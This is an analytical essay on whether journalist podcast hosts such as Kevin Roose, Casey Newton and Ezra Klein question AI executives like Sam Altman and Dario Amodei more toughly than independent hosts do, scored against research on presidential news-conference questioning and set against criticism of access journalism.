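# Do journalist podcast hosts press AI leaders harder? Hard Fork, Ezra Klein and the price of access

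## The shows, their hosts and what counts as a hard question

Heads of artificial intelligence companies often give long podcast interviews, which are among the few occasions when outsiders can question them at length in public. The guests include Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Some hosts are working journalists, while others run their own shows without a newsroom. People who follow the industry disagree about which kind of host gets more out of these guests. Journalists have a professional duty to challenge powerful people, which ought to make them tougher, but they also need those people to keep agreeing to interviews, which might make them softer.

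Two New York Times podcasts make good test cases because both hosted the leaders of the largest AI companies and had the backing of a major newspaper.

### The Ezra Klein Show and Hard Fork

Ezra Klein co-founded the news site Vox and left to join the Times's Opinion section as a columnist and podcast host in January 2021, according to The Hill's *Vox’s Ezra Klein to join New York Times as columnist, podcast host*. On The Ezra Klein Show he interviews politicians, scholars and other guests at length. He had interviewed Altman and Hassabis before Amodei came on in April 2024, and the notes to that episode, New York Times Opinion's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, point listeners to the earlier conversations.

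Hard Fork was a weekly technology show hosted by Kevin Roose, then a Times technology columnist, and Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer. Roose recounts in *Leaving The Times* that they first pitched a chat show about cryptocurrency and other tech trends of 2021, rather than AI, and the Times turned it down. When the journalist Kara Swisher later left her Times podcast, its feed became available for a technology show, and Hard Fork launched there in October 2022.

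OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. According to Newton's farewell column, *What was Hard Fork?* (2026), the hosts began to take language models and their makers very seriously after the release, and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests. Roose had written a book on AI and had sources in the industry. In February 2023 he published a long, disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which drew wide attention to the show's new subject. "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened," Newton writes. He adds that the hosts quizzed the executives on safety from the start, though he is judging his own show. By June 2026 Roose could count two interviews with Altman, two with Amodei and three with Hassabis.

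Hard Fork ended in September 2026, a month later than Roose had planned. He and Newton left to make Machine Gods, a twice-weekly AI podcast in partnership with the public radio network NPR. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Kevin Roose and Casey Newton partner with NPR for new AI show*, reported that one episode a week is for interviews and the other for news, and that the hosts own the company equally while NPR handles distribution and sells the advertising. The show launched in October. In *Introducing Machine Gods*, Newton and Roose (2026) call their approach "AI realism", by which they mean taking both the warnings and the progress seriously without treating any outcome as inevitable. Roose appears to hold no post at the Times any more, as his website biography lists him as a contributing writer at The Atlantic and describes his Times column as a past role.

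### How an interview comes about

Klein had noticed that people building AI kept placing what sounded like science fiction about two years away, and he asked Amodei on to describe what he saw coming. An invitation to explain a forecast sets up a different conversation from an invitation to answer for a broken promise. Host and guest may also agree beforehand on what they will talk about. Clayman (2007) notes in *Questions in Broadcast Journalism* that such negotiation often precedes broadcast interviews and that journalists almost never mention it on air, because it makes the exchange look less independent. A listener can't tell from the recording whether Klein, Roose or Newton agreed to any limits with their AI guests.

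The shows also prepare differently. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast without a newsroom, says in *Dwarkesh Patel prepping notes* (2026) that he spends about a week preparing for each guest. Klein has two researchers and a fact-checker alongside his producers, according to the credits in The Webby Awards' *The Ezra Klein Show* (2024), and the Amodei episode also had a senior editor. In Hard Fork's early months, the head of the Times's audio department got up before dawn to edit each week's episode, and Newton credits one producer with catching whatever might bore or confuse the audience.

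Editing and fact-checking have a limited effect on how tough an interview is. An editor can cut a rambling answer, and a fact-checker can catch a host's mistaken premise or a guest's false figure before release, but neither can add a question the host failed to ask unless the host arranges another session. These checks help even less on stage, where the audience hears everything immediately and the host has to spot an evasion and respond within seconds. Hard Fork recorded some of its interviews on stage, including one in June 2025 with Altman and Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. *Roose, Newton sign with talent agency* (Roush, 2026) reports another, in April 2026, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

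Guests gain a fairly select audience. An older programme note, Cal Performances' *Ezra Klein*, put Klein's show at more than half a million downloads per episode. Newton told Flynn and Fischer, for *Machine Gods*, that one attraction of radio was its reach among people close to policymaking in Washington, whom AI companies have good reason to want as listeners.

The host gets a guest whom people want to hear, and famous names help to sell the show. NPR (2026), for example, announced Machine Gods with a promise to give its audiences "access to the leaders actively shaping the future of technology". Access can also help a host's work outside the podcast. Roose's 2026 book on the AI race draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hosts could lose these benefits, but that doesn't show that any of them went easy on a guest.

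Access here means a powerful person's willingness to give interviews, which they can withdraw. A show keeps its audience whoever the next guest is, and not every good guest is powerful. For the second episode of Machine Gods, for example, the hosts invited two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

### Where the categories blur

A journalist host works as a reporter or columnist under a published ethics policy, usually with editors and fact-checkers. An independent host runs a show without a newsroom. Independent hosts include Patel, the computer scientist Lex Fridman and the economist Tyler Cowen. The distinction is useful, but three of the hosts do not fit neatly into either group.

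Klein is a journalist with all the support just described, but he writes opinion, so nobody expects him to hide his views as a news reporter would. He told WPR's *Journalist Ezra Klein on fact, opinion and when to take yourself out* that he believes in transparency more than in what people have called objectivity. This may help him as an interviewer, because a columnist can say "I think you're wrong about this", while a reporter would normally look for a critic to quote.

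Newton had never worked at the Times when he and Roose pitched Hard Fork. The Times produced the show and supplied the staff, but Newton kept running Platformer, which he founded and owns. Under Platformer's published *Ethics policy*, he takes no paid consulting or speaking work from companies he covers, those companies cannot advertise in the newsletter, and he discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. He wrote these rules, and he has no employer at Platformer to enforce them.

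With Machine Gods, Roose has moved in the same direction. Both men are still journalists in the ordinary sense, and they have hired experienced producers, but those producers now work for the hosts. A producer can talk an employer out of a soft question more easily than overrule him. It seems fair to count Hard Fork as a journalists' show and Machine Gods as a borderline case.

### What makes a question hard

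Listeners tend to judge how tough a question is by how it sounds, and they disagree. Steven Clayman and John Heritage, sociologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a way to measure it. They first compared reporters' questions to Presidents Eisenhower and Reagan at news conferences, and found that reporters were more aggressive with Reagan on all ten features they measured. *Historical Trends in Questioning Presidents, 1953-2000* (Clayman, Elliott and colleagues, 2006) then extended the method to every president from Eisenhower to Clinton, using a sample of 164 news conferences and 4,608 questions. Coders worked through the transcripts in pairs and had to agree on each decision.

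The scheme has four dimensions. The researchers analysed one ingredient of adversarialness, which they called accountability, separately.

| Measure | What it captures | What coders looked for | Highest share of questions in any presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | Enterprise instead of passivity | Opening statements, several questions at once, follow-ups (at least two of these) | 35% |
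| Directness | Bluntness instead of caution | No softening phrase such as "could I ask" or "would you care to" | A majority (76% over the whole period) |
| Assertiveness | A push towards one answer | Slanted opening statements, "isn't it…?" forms (yes/no questions only) | 15% |
| Adversarialness | Opposition to the president | A critical opening statement, or a critical stance throughout | 18% |
| Accountability | A demand for justification | "Why did you…?" or "How could you…?" | 6% |

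All five measures rose over the half-century, which Clayman and colleagues read as a long decline in deference. Directness rose slowly and steadily, while the other four were low until 1968, rose from Nixon through Reagan's first term, fell until 1992 and rose again under Clinton. Yet most questions in every period were not aggressive, and 88 per cent of the whole sample had no adversarial content. An interviewer who spends most of an hour on friendly or neutral questions is therefore not unusual, and is better judged on the few moments when something is at stake for the guest.

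The coding also gives a reason to distrust overall impressions. When the team recoded ten conferences to see how well its judgements held up, agreement was almost perfect on whether a question had an opening statement or came bundled with others. It was much weaker on whether a question was hostile as a whole (0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Narrow questions about an exchange get steadier answers than "was that tough?", and four of them will do for podcasts:

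1. Did the question carry a critical premise?
2. Did the host follow up?
3. Did the host bring outside evidence?
4. Did the guest make a checkable commitment?

A critical premise is a statement, built into a question, that counts against the guest's position. In the mild form, the guest can simply deny the statement. In 1956, for example, a reporter told Eisenhower that his opponent Adlai Stevenson had accused Republicans of taking credit for Democrats' progress on civil rights, and asked whether he would care to comment. In the strong form, the guest has to dispute the premise before answering the question. In 1981 a reporter said that Reagan had changed his tax plan whenever business complained, and asked whether other interest groups might learn to yell loudly enough too. The strong form only works if the premise is sound. Clayman describes an interviewer who asked the British union leader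 Arthur Scargill about "your marxism", and Scargill replied that only the press had ever called him a Marxist.

A follow-up is another question on the same point after a vague, evasive or incomplete answer. One BBC interviewer asked the British politician Edward Heath three times whether he liked his rival Harold Wilson. Heath never said yes or no, but by the third attempt it was clear he was avoiding the question. At presidential news conferences, only about one question in six was a follow-up, partly because the president could call on somebody else. A podcast host has the guest alone for the whole conversation, so letting a vague answer pass is much more clearly the host's choice.

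Outside evidence means facts, documents or testimony from someone other than the guest. In 1982 a reporter listed one faulty weapon after another, citing Navy testers and a presidential science adviser, before asking Reagan whether his arms build-up was money well spent. Some citations give a reason to ask a question but no evidence of what the guest did. When the CBS anchor Dan Rather pressed George Bush in 1988 about the Iran-Contra affair, in which the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, he cited a poll in which a third of Republicans thought Bush was hiding something. Journalists also quote critics to look neutral, as Clayman shows, and attributing a claim to "some people" provides no evidence for it.

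The last test is whether the guest makes a checkable commitment, meaning a statement specific enough for later events to show it right or wrong. The presidential research has no equivalent test, since it scored only the questions. "We will publish the test results before release" passes, but "We take safety very seriously" does not. A BBC interviewer sought a similar kind of commitment in 1989, when Margaret Thatcher's government had promised to join the European exchange rate mechanism "when the time is right". He remarked that people took this to mean never, and asked her to define the conditions. A guest may also volunteer a commitment without being pressed, so the exchange just before it matters too.

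Comparing hosts on these tests needs some care, because the same host may well press harder in a month when the guest's company is in trouble. Clayman, Heritage and colleagues (2007) began with the observation that journalists' conduct varies with circumstances, and in *When Does the Watchdog Bark?* they studied which conditions go with aggressive questioning.

Hostility is not on the list, and the presidential research helps explain why. Directness, the measure closest to plain rudeness or courtesy, changed differently from the other measures over the decades, and Clayman and colleagues tie it more to general norms of politeness than to journalism. Individual questions also show that bluntness and difficulty are separate. The reporter who portrayed Reagan as caving in to business began the actual question with "I just wondered". Another reporter asked Eisenhower, with no softening phrase,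 for his analysis of recent peace overtures from Russia and China, which was a very easy question. In his interview with Bush, Rather asked "How could you sign on to such a policy?", which is closer to an accusation than a question, but with both men talking at once, Bush got away with saying that he had signed on for the same reason as the president.

Podcasts are more relaxed than broadcast interviews, where interviewers avoid even an "uh huh" that might sound like agreement. Roose wanted Hard Fork to be "a good hang", and its producers made a point of having somebody laugh before the theme music, so a listener who judges an interview's toughness by its tone will mark the show down before the guest speaks.

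## The case that journalist hosts press harder

The case that journalists press harder rests mainly on their interviewing habits and who pays them. Reporters learn to notice when someone hasn't answered a question and to ask it again. A host who came to podcasting from computer science or economics may never have had to practise this. Journalists are also paid by a publisher rather than the industry they cover, so an annoyed chief executive has little power over their income, and an editor can handle any complaints.

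The Times is a very good example of a publisher that clearly isn't counting on an AI company's goodwill. It was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement when Altman and Lightcap came on stage in June 2025. The Hard Fork episode did carry advertisements for IBM's business AI, but IBM was not the guest.

### Klein and Amodei, April 2024

Klein asked his hardest question after Amodei volunteered a worry. The blog post *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve [Beware the intellectual monoculture]* (2024) reproduces the exchange, in which Amodei said he was uncomfortable with the power his company might come to hold and that there was something undemocratic about private actors having so much of it. Klein replied that he had heard some version of this from the heads of most AI companies, perhaps all, and that it reminded him of the prayer "Lord, grant me chastity but not yet".

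He backed up the jibe by saying that Amazon had just given Anthropic $2.75 billion and did not want a government to nationalise its investment. Microsoft and Google, he said, would feel the same about theirs. This is a strong example of a critical premise, because Amodei could not answer without first explaining why a company would hand over power later, when it had more to lose.

Klein then raised the same doubt about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. He pointed out that Anthropic would face its hardest decisions under the policy years later, when more money would be involved, society would depend more on AI and the founders would be more famous.

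The policy sorts models and safeguards into numbered safety levels. Amodei compared them to the biosafety levels of virology labs, according to This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*. When Klein told him to be specific, Amodei said he expected level 3 in 2024 or 2025, and level 4, where a model might "replicate and survive in the wild", between 2025 and 2028. Referring to Klein's prayer, he said that "not now" didn't mean when he was old and grey.

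Forecasts with dates count as checkable commitments, but Dario Amodei's forecast about AI models by the end of 2025 was less checkable than it looked. It became a question for forecasters, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, which could resolve as yes if Amodei himself announced that models had met the condition.

Klein raised a serious concern about interpretability, the attempt to work out what is happening inside a model, but followed it with a gentle question. He said the celebrated recent results gave only the vaguest idea of what went on in toy models, perhaps enough to understand something as complex as an inchworm, while companies were trying to build a superintelligence. Then he asked Amodei how he felt about that. Amodei said he shared the concern and saw a path forward, and that Anthropic was putting as many resources as possible into the work. Nobody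 could check that last claim. If Klein had asked what share of Anthropic's computing power went to interpretability, Amodei would have had to give a number or decline to.

More usefully, Amodei admitted in the same answer that Anthropic had to "keep up with the market" and that other companies would carry on if it stopped.

Klein also returned to AI's energy use and to the unpaid use of other people's work as training data after Amodei's first answer on each. In a later case against Anthropic, a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled in June 2025 that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that the company's use of more than seven million pirated copies was not, as Newton reported in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. The case ended in what Nicorvo (2026), in *A Clanker of a Creator*, calls the largest copyright settlement in American history. A chief executive can talk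 for some time about whether writers deserve payment, but Anthropic paid over the narrower question of where it got its books.

### What became of Amodei's answers

Amodei's date for level 3 roughly held up, in that the safeguards arrived in the period he had named. Anthropic switched on level 3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers, which are programs that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. But it said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was capable enough to need these protections, and was acting as a precaution.

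Level 4 is harder to score. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said it had deliberately left level 4 and above "largely undefined" and had hoped to fill in the detail later. A forecast that models will reach level 4 by 2028 is hard to prove wrong if nobody has settled what level 4 is. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an essay that appeared just after Opus 4, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, which concerned this level. Even where Anthropic had written thresholds down, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed them. Getting a date from Amodei was useful, but an exact description of what would count as level 4, and of who would decide, would have been more useful.

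In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the part of the policy that Klein had doubted. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires a published roadmap of safety plans, which the company describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead, Fortune (2026) reported.

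Amodei had told Klein nearly the same thing two years earlier, in that answer about interpretability. "Keep up with the market" was a better guide than the dates to whether the pause commitment would survive serious competition.

Klein's scepticism also held up, though not for all of his reasons. He had expected money to get in the way of Anthropic's commitments, but the company blames tests too ambiguous to support a public case, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that no company could manage alone. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic simply broke its commitments. By June 2026, according to Fortune, the company was advocating a pause in AI development while racing OpenAI to go public.

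Still, Klein mostly did not challenge the forecast itself. The episode's title is about what happens if Amodei is right, and the notes from New York Times Opinion are about what the line on his graph means "for the rest of us". A guest asked about consequences does not have to defend the line. Amodei gave Klein a chance to challenge it when he said that he was extrapolating and that his only evidence was that the predictions had been correct for the last few years. Klein instead pursued the remark about power that came just after.

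The blogger who reproduced the exchange objected to this faith in scaling, the idea that models keep improving as companies add data and computing power. He or she expected the improvement to level off within a decade or two. Progress since then has been fast enough that the forecast did little to mislead Klein's listeners. Still, a host who accepts the premise is relying on the guest to be right about it.

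### Hard Fork Live, June 2025

Roose and Newton had much less control over their interview, which took place on 24 June 2025 before nearly 700 people in San Francisco. By Newton's account, Altman asked backstage for "interesting questions only", and Newton told Altman to feel free to troll him on stage. Altman replied that he didn't strike first but did strike back.

The hosts went on stage first, planning to talk for a few minutes about OpenAI's busy year. Roose also planned to explain that he had no part in the Times lawsuit and could not discuss it. Before he had explained this, Altman and Lightcap walked on and sat down, and Altman asked whether the hosts were going to talk about "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy".

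He was referring to a dispute over evidence. A few weeks earlier the judge had ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's logs, including chats that users had deleted. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) also found the order "very worrying". The complaint had some substance, but the Times would naturally want to see what ChatGPT had written, because the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT reproduces copyrighted material. Newton made that point in Platformer two days later, but neither host made it on stage.

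Altman asked Roose what he thought of his employer's position. Roose asked whether Altman was trying to get him fired, then said that people should read the filings and make up their own minds. For a minute or two, Altman was interviewing the hosts about the one subject Roose couldn't discuss. Roose retaliated by sympathising with how hard it must be when someone uses your data in a way you don't want. PC Gamer's *OpenAI execs whine about the New York Times lawsuit and user privacy* and Al-Sibai's *Journalists Just Roasted Sam Altman To His Face* both treated the exchange as a win for the journalists.

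It was a good joke about a serious charge, that OpenAI had trained its models on other people's work without permission. But Roose never phrased the charge as a question. One of the hosts said "let's get started with the questions", and Altman did not have to respond.

Five of the questions that followed put something at stake for OpenAI and had a critical premise. They scored lower on the other three tests.

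| Topic | Outside evidence | Follow-up | Checkable commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsening hallucinations | The host's own use of the model | None | Yes, loosely |
| Relations with Microsoft | A Wall Street Journal report | A joke | None |
| Entry-level jobs | Amodei's forecast, then listeners' letters | Yes | None |
| Regulation | Altman's own testimony to Congress | None | None |
| Users in mental crisis | News stories | Yes | None |

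The exchange on jobs was the best of them. A host cited Amodei's recent claim that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within one to five years. Lightcap said there was no evidence of it, and compared the concern to worrying about Microsoft Excel. The host replied that listeners had written in after losing junior coding jobs, and that if OpenAI's models got as good as Altman was promising, junior coders would not be the only people affected. That reasoning was hard to dispute, although a few letters prove very little about the labour market. Altman conceded, without giving a number or a date, that whole categories of jobs might go and that there would be "real pain", coming faster than in earlier technological changes. He expected better jobs to replace them.

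Newton's question about mental health also worked because he followed up. He asked about people whom chatbots had led into conspiracy theories or apparent mystical experiences, and Altman listed OpenAI's measures, such as suggesting professional help. Newton then asked whether the company had considered a plain warning that ChatGPT is not God. Altman admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to make a warning get through to users who were close to psychosis, which was probably the most serious statement of the evening. Lightcap followed with a story about a man in Costa Rica who had wept because ChatGPT saved his marriage. Roose joked that this made things even, since a chatbot (Bing's, in 2023) had once tried to break up his own marriage, and the conversation moved on to whether Altman's child would have AI friends. Nobody asked how many users were at risk, or what OpenAI would do until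 it had a warning that worked.

The hosts' question about Microsoft began as real reporting. One of them asked Altman about a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI executives were considering a complaint to the government about anti-competitive behaviour by Microsoft. Altman described a "super nice call" with Satya Nadella the day before and acknowledged some points of tension. One of the hosts rightly called this a non-denial denial, but then said "Just kidding" and changed the subject. A more stubborn interviewer would have asked again whether OpenAI had considered a complaint, because Altman had not said.

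Roose's question on regulation was just as well prepared. He pointed out that Altman had asked Congress for more AI regulation two years earlier but had since supported a light touch and federal limits on state laws. He then offered Altman an easy answer by asking whether he had seen the rules people were writing and thought "not like that". Altman said that he still wanted some regulation, disliked a patchwork of state laws, and had become something like jaded about policymakers' ability to keep up. He wanted a framework for "really risky capabilities" but did not name a rule he would accept, and the hosts did not ask for one.

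The hosts did not follow up on the question about hallucinations, but it still drew a concession and a promise from Altman. One host, who used OpenAI's product every day, complained that o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, lied more than its predecessors. Altman agreed that it had got a little worse, as Ticong (2025) also reported in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Calls Microsoft Partnership ‘Wonderfully Good,’ Criticizes NYT’s Data Demand*, and said the next version would be much better. The promise seems to have held. When GPT-5 came out that August, Newton wrote in Platformer that it seemed to hallucinate less.

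Much of the rest was banter. The hosts asked whether Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was hiring away OpenAI's researchers, really believed in superintelligence, and Lightcap said he thought Zuckerberg believed that he himself was superintelligent. The hosts also asked if the hiring had shaken the guests' confidence, and the guests said they were feeling good. Within days it emerged that Meta had hired at least four people from OpenAI, including one who had helped to build o1, and Newton admitted that the matter would have been harder to dismiss if he had known.

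### Who won the walk-on?

Newton was pleased with the interview. He wrote in Platformer that he had sat through many bland interviews with technology executives, but this one taught him something. He ran out of time to ask Altman how he had changed as a leader, but thought Altman had shown him anyway by trying to unsettle the hosts. In 2023, Altman had a reputation for telling people what they wanted to hear. Newton concluded that he now followed only his own rules. One of the hosts said on Hard Fork that he had learned more about Altman from the few minutes before the interview than from the interview itself, which suggests the questions were not very revealing.

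Newton's reading depends on a guess about motive. The guests said on stage that someone had pushed them out early, and the hosts decided afterwards that nobody had. Newton had also just invited Altman to troll him. Even if Newton is right about Altman's temperament, that is a separate subject from what OpenAI will do about psychotic users or its quarrel with Microsoft.

A less flattering account seems at least as plausible. Altman took over the opening, put the hosts on the defensive about a lawsuit neither had any part in, and made Roose's employer the problem. The backing of a large newspaper, which is supposed to make a journalist bolder, gave Altman a way to attack Roose and left Roose unable to reply on the merits, as a host without an employer would have been free to do.

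Altman emailed that night to apologise, saying he had been "such an asshole". In August OpenAI invited Newton to an on-the-record dinner with Altman and other executives, so Newton had not lost his access. But Altman had done most of the attacking that evening, so the invitation doesn't show how OpenAI would have treated a host who attacked first.

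## The case that access softens journalists too

Critics say these hosts practice access journalism, meaning reporting that goes easy on sources to keep them available. Only a few people run the leading AI labs, and far more shows want them than they have time for. They can therefore choose their interviewers, and they will tend to choose people who have been pleasant to them or to their peers. A host who would like Altman or Amodei back next year knows this and leaves out the question most likely to offend him, even if nobody at the company has made a threat or a request.

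This argument mixes two claims, that hosts soften to keep their guests and that guests pick hosts who were already soft. Karl Bode, a freelance reporter, made the second claim in April 2026 on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, in the episode *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism*. He said chief executives choose certain reporters "because they know that reporter won't really push them", so landing the interview doesn't prove skill. The show's host, Paris Marx, gave the example of Alex Heath, formerly of The Verge, who regularly got one of the first interviews when Mark Zuckerberg had a big announcement. If Bode is right, a journalist who has never held back a question may still have been chosen because his usual questions are easy.

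Journalists can also soften over time, at least on other beats. Jemele Hill told CJR's *How Does Access Work Now?* that she covered Michigan State's football and basketball teams for six years, until people were inviting her to dinner and players' parents wanted to spend time with her. She worried that she was getting too chummy and asked her bosses for another beat, which somebody who has built a company around an AI podcast can't easily do.

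In *Whoops, The Tech Press Mythologized Another Unethical Asshole*, Bode uses the term "CEO said a thing!" journalism for repeating a chief executive's claims without context, correction or expert analysis. He mostly has news articles in mind, where the problem is easy to fix because a reporter can phone an academic and add a paragraph. In an interview, the guest makes the claim directly to the audience, and the host has to know enough to challenge it on the spot.

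Sam Harnett, a former technology reporter for the San Francisco station KQED, thinks founder interviews have a built-in slant. He told Loewinger, in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, that they cast founders as heroes who overcome adversity. Loewinger gives an example from 2018, when the NPR host Guy Raz asked John Zimmer of the ride-hailing company Lyft how long it took to "overcome those initial regulatory challenges". That question also has a premise, but it favours the guest because it treats the law as an obstacle to success.

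Marx's AI example in the same programme was a 2023 segment of CBS's 60 Minutes that included an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers that a Google program had picked up Bengali, the language of Bangladesh, without being trained in it. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, then pointed out that, according to Google's own documents, the training data had included Bengali text. But Pelley may not have known this, and the same explanation could apply to most of the critics' examples.

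### Friendlier places to talk

A journalist can bargain with a powerful guest only by offering something the guest can't easily get elsewhere. Matthew Belloni, a former editor of the Hollywood Reporter, told CJR that a magazine cover used to be valuable enough for a star to risk letting a reporter into their home for a week. Now the star can choose from many podcasts that reach the right audience and whose hosts ask nothing uncomfortable. If something awkward does come up, the host will probably cut it.

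The same has happened in technology. Steven Levy, who has covered the industry for more than four decades, told CJR in May 2025 that Zuckerberg "doesn't need us anymore." Levy said Zuckerberg could now get his message across through podcasters who wouldn't press him, including one who had asked him where he went to college.

OpenAI went a step further in April 2026 and bought a show. TBPN is a live technology talk show that runs for three hours every weekday. CTV News' *OpenAI buys tech talk show TBPN in push to shape AI narrative* describes its hosts banging a gong when guests announce how much money they have raised. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its own guests and making its own editorial decisions. It also put the show in its strategy department and said the show's staff would help with marketing. TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN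 in Major Move Into Media* reported that TBPN would also wind down its advertising business. That makes the show more dependent on OpenAI.

Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported Altman saying he didn't expect TBPN's hosts to go any easier on OpenAI. Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, thought the promise of independence was irrelevant because the show had never been inclined to do hard-hitting pieces. KQ2 quoted Peers and cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI paid in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars for the show.

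OpenAI's purchase of TBPN probably matters less for how the show will cover OpenAI than for how easily Altman can now turn down other hosts. If Roose or Klein wants an hour on a subject Altman dislikes, he can go on TBPN instead. Other hosts can also see from the price that a friendly show can be worth a great deal to a company it covers. Journalists still have credibility with people who don't already like the guest, and OpenAI seems to value this, since it called editorial independence "foundational" to TBPN's credibility.

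### What critics say about Roose, Newton and Klein

The harshest writing about these hosts concerns their beliefs. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, a 2025 newsletter, Ed Zitron calls Roose an "Anthropic marketing intern" and asks how it is "every time with Casey and Kevin". He was attacking a column in which Roose repeated Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs and backed it with stories from technology executives, though Roose conceded that such stories don't add up to mass joblessness. Zitron says nobody coordinates this sort of coverage, because editors and writers are already waiting for the next trend to follow.

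On Tech Won't Save Us, Marx complained that Roose had bought into cryptocurrency until it collapsed and had then become a booster for AI. In Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose*, Albert Burneko listed access to industry figures among the obvious incentives, but he found the list unconvincing and settled on the theory that Roose picks whoever he thinks will win. Criticism of Klein has been milder. In *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer objects to Klein's calls for still more coverage of AI, an objection unrelated to how Klein questions people.

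None of these critics identifies an interview in which Roose, Newton or Klein held back a question to keep a guest. They think the hosts are credulous, which would produce much the same interviews as fear of losing access. A host who thinks Amodei is probably right will ask him what happens next, as Klein did, and won't think of this as going easy on him.

Whether that counts against the host depends on whether the guest was right. Zitron wrote in mid-2025 that nothing language models did was transformative, but AI has since advanced much more as Roose expected than as Zitron did. The column's evidence about jobs was still thin. Critics have interests too, and Longreads notes that Zitron still works as a publicist, mostly for technology clients, including some in AI.

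Newton and Roose answer the charge of boosterism with "AI realism", an approach they announced when they launched Machine Gods. They think journalism's incentives almost always push reporters to ask what is bad about a technology, and Newsroom America's *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) quotes them calling it "hollow and timid" to be unable to ask what could go right. In a promotional email summarised in Newsroom America's *NPR launching new AI podcast 'Machine Gods'* (2026), they also promised to explain what AI companies are doing, not just what the companies say they are doing.

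They have a point about their profession. Journalists also want other reporters' approval, and they earn more of it by embarrassing Altman than by agreeing with him. But this defends the hosts' judgement about AI, and doesn't show whether they would risk losing access to Altman by asking a question.

### Access, personal ties and the employer

People who accuse a host of a conflict of interest may mean any of several things, and these would not all bias the host in the same direction.

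The pressure from access is probably strongest when a journalist is writing a book. A weekly show that loses one chief executive can book somebody else, but a journalist can't write an inside account without sources inside the companies. Kevin Roose's book is titled *The AGI Chronicles: The Inside Story of the Race to Create an Artificial Superintelligence*, according to the New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. While reporting it, he had a reason to stay on decent terms with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Klein, for instance, did not share, though this doesn't show that he acted on it.

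Newton's tie to Anthropic is different because his fiancé works there, and would still work there if Amodei never gave another interview. The obvious worry is that Newton will go easy on Anthropic, but he could instead be harder on OpenAI, or overcompensate and be harder on Anthropic.

An employer's interests can make a journalist's coverage tougher or softer. The Times's lawsuit left Roose free to be tough on OpenAI about anything except the lawsuit. The Financial Times has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Its editor, Roula Khalaf, had lunch with Altman at his farm in the Napa Valley in May 2025, and The Spectator's *Why do journalists go easy on Sam Altman?* listed what she left out. She mentioned questions about the use of other people's intellectual property, but not the lawsuits against OpenAI. She didn't ask about students cheating with ChatGPT or the Israeli army's use of AI to choose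 targets.

Khalaf disclosed the licensing deal in the article, so readers could judge it for themselves. The Spectator's writer didn't accuse her of protecting the deal, and thought "clueless" was a more accurate word than "fawning".

Machine Gods has replaced an employer with funders. According to Newsroom America, these include the Hewlett Foundation, Emerson Collective and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and the hosts say that none of them will influence editorial decisions. Tarbell deserves the most attention because OpenAI has already objected to it. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that after NBC News revealed OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofit critics, OpenAI complained privately that a Tarbell fellowship had paid the reporter. The Future of Life Institute, a Tarbell backer that warns about AI risks, appeared in the story, and NBC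 added a disclosure. Another backer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has ties to Anthropic, according to Tani.

Disclosure helps most with something like Newton's engagement, because it is a single, lasting fact that listeners can allow for whenever Anthropic comes up. It helps less with a lawsuit, because even if a host explains why he won't discuss the Times case, the audience still doesn't hear the questions. With access there is usually nothing to disclose, since every interviewer wants guests to come back and wanting that is not a tie to a company.

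Journalists can recuse themselves as well as disclose their conflicts. Levy sits on the council of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and he abstained when it voted on suing OpenAI and Microsoft, because he writes about both. On Hard Fork, Newton could similarly leave the hardest Anthropic questions to Roose. That would address the conflict created by Newton's engagement, but not the one created by Roose's need for sources for his book.

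### Putting the challenge to somebody else

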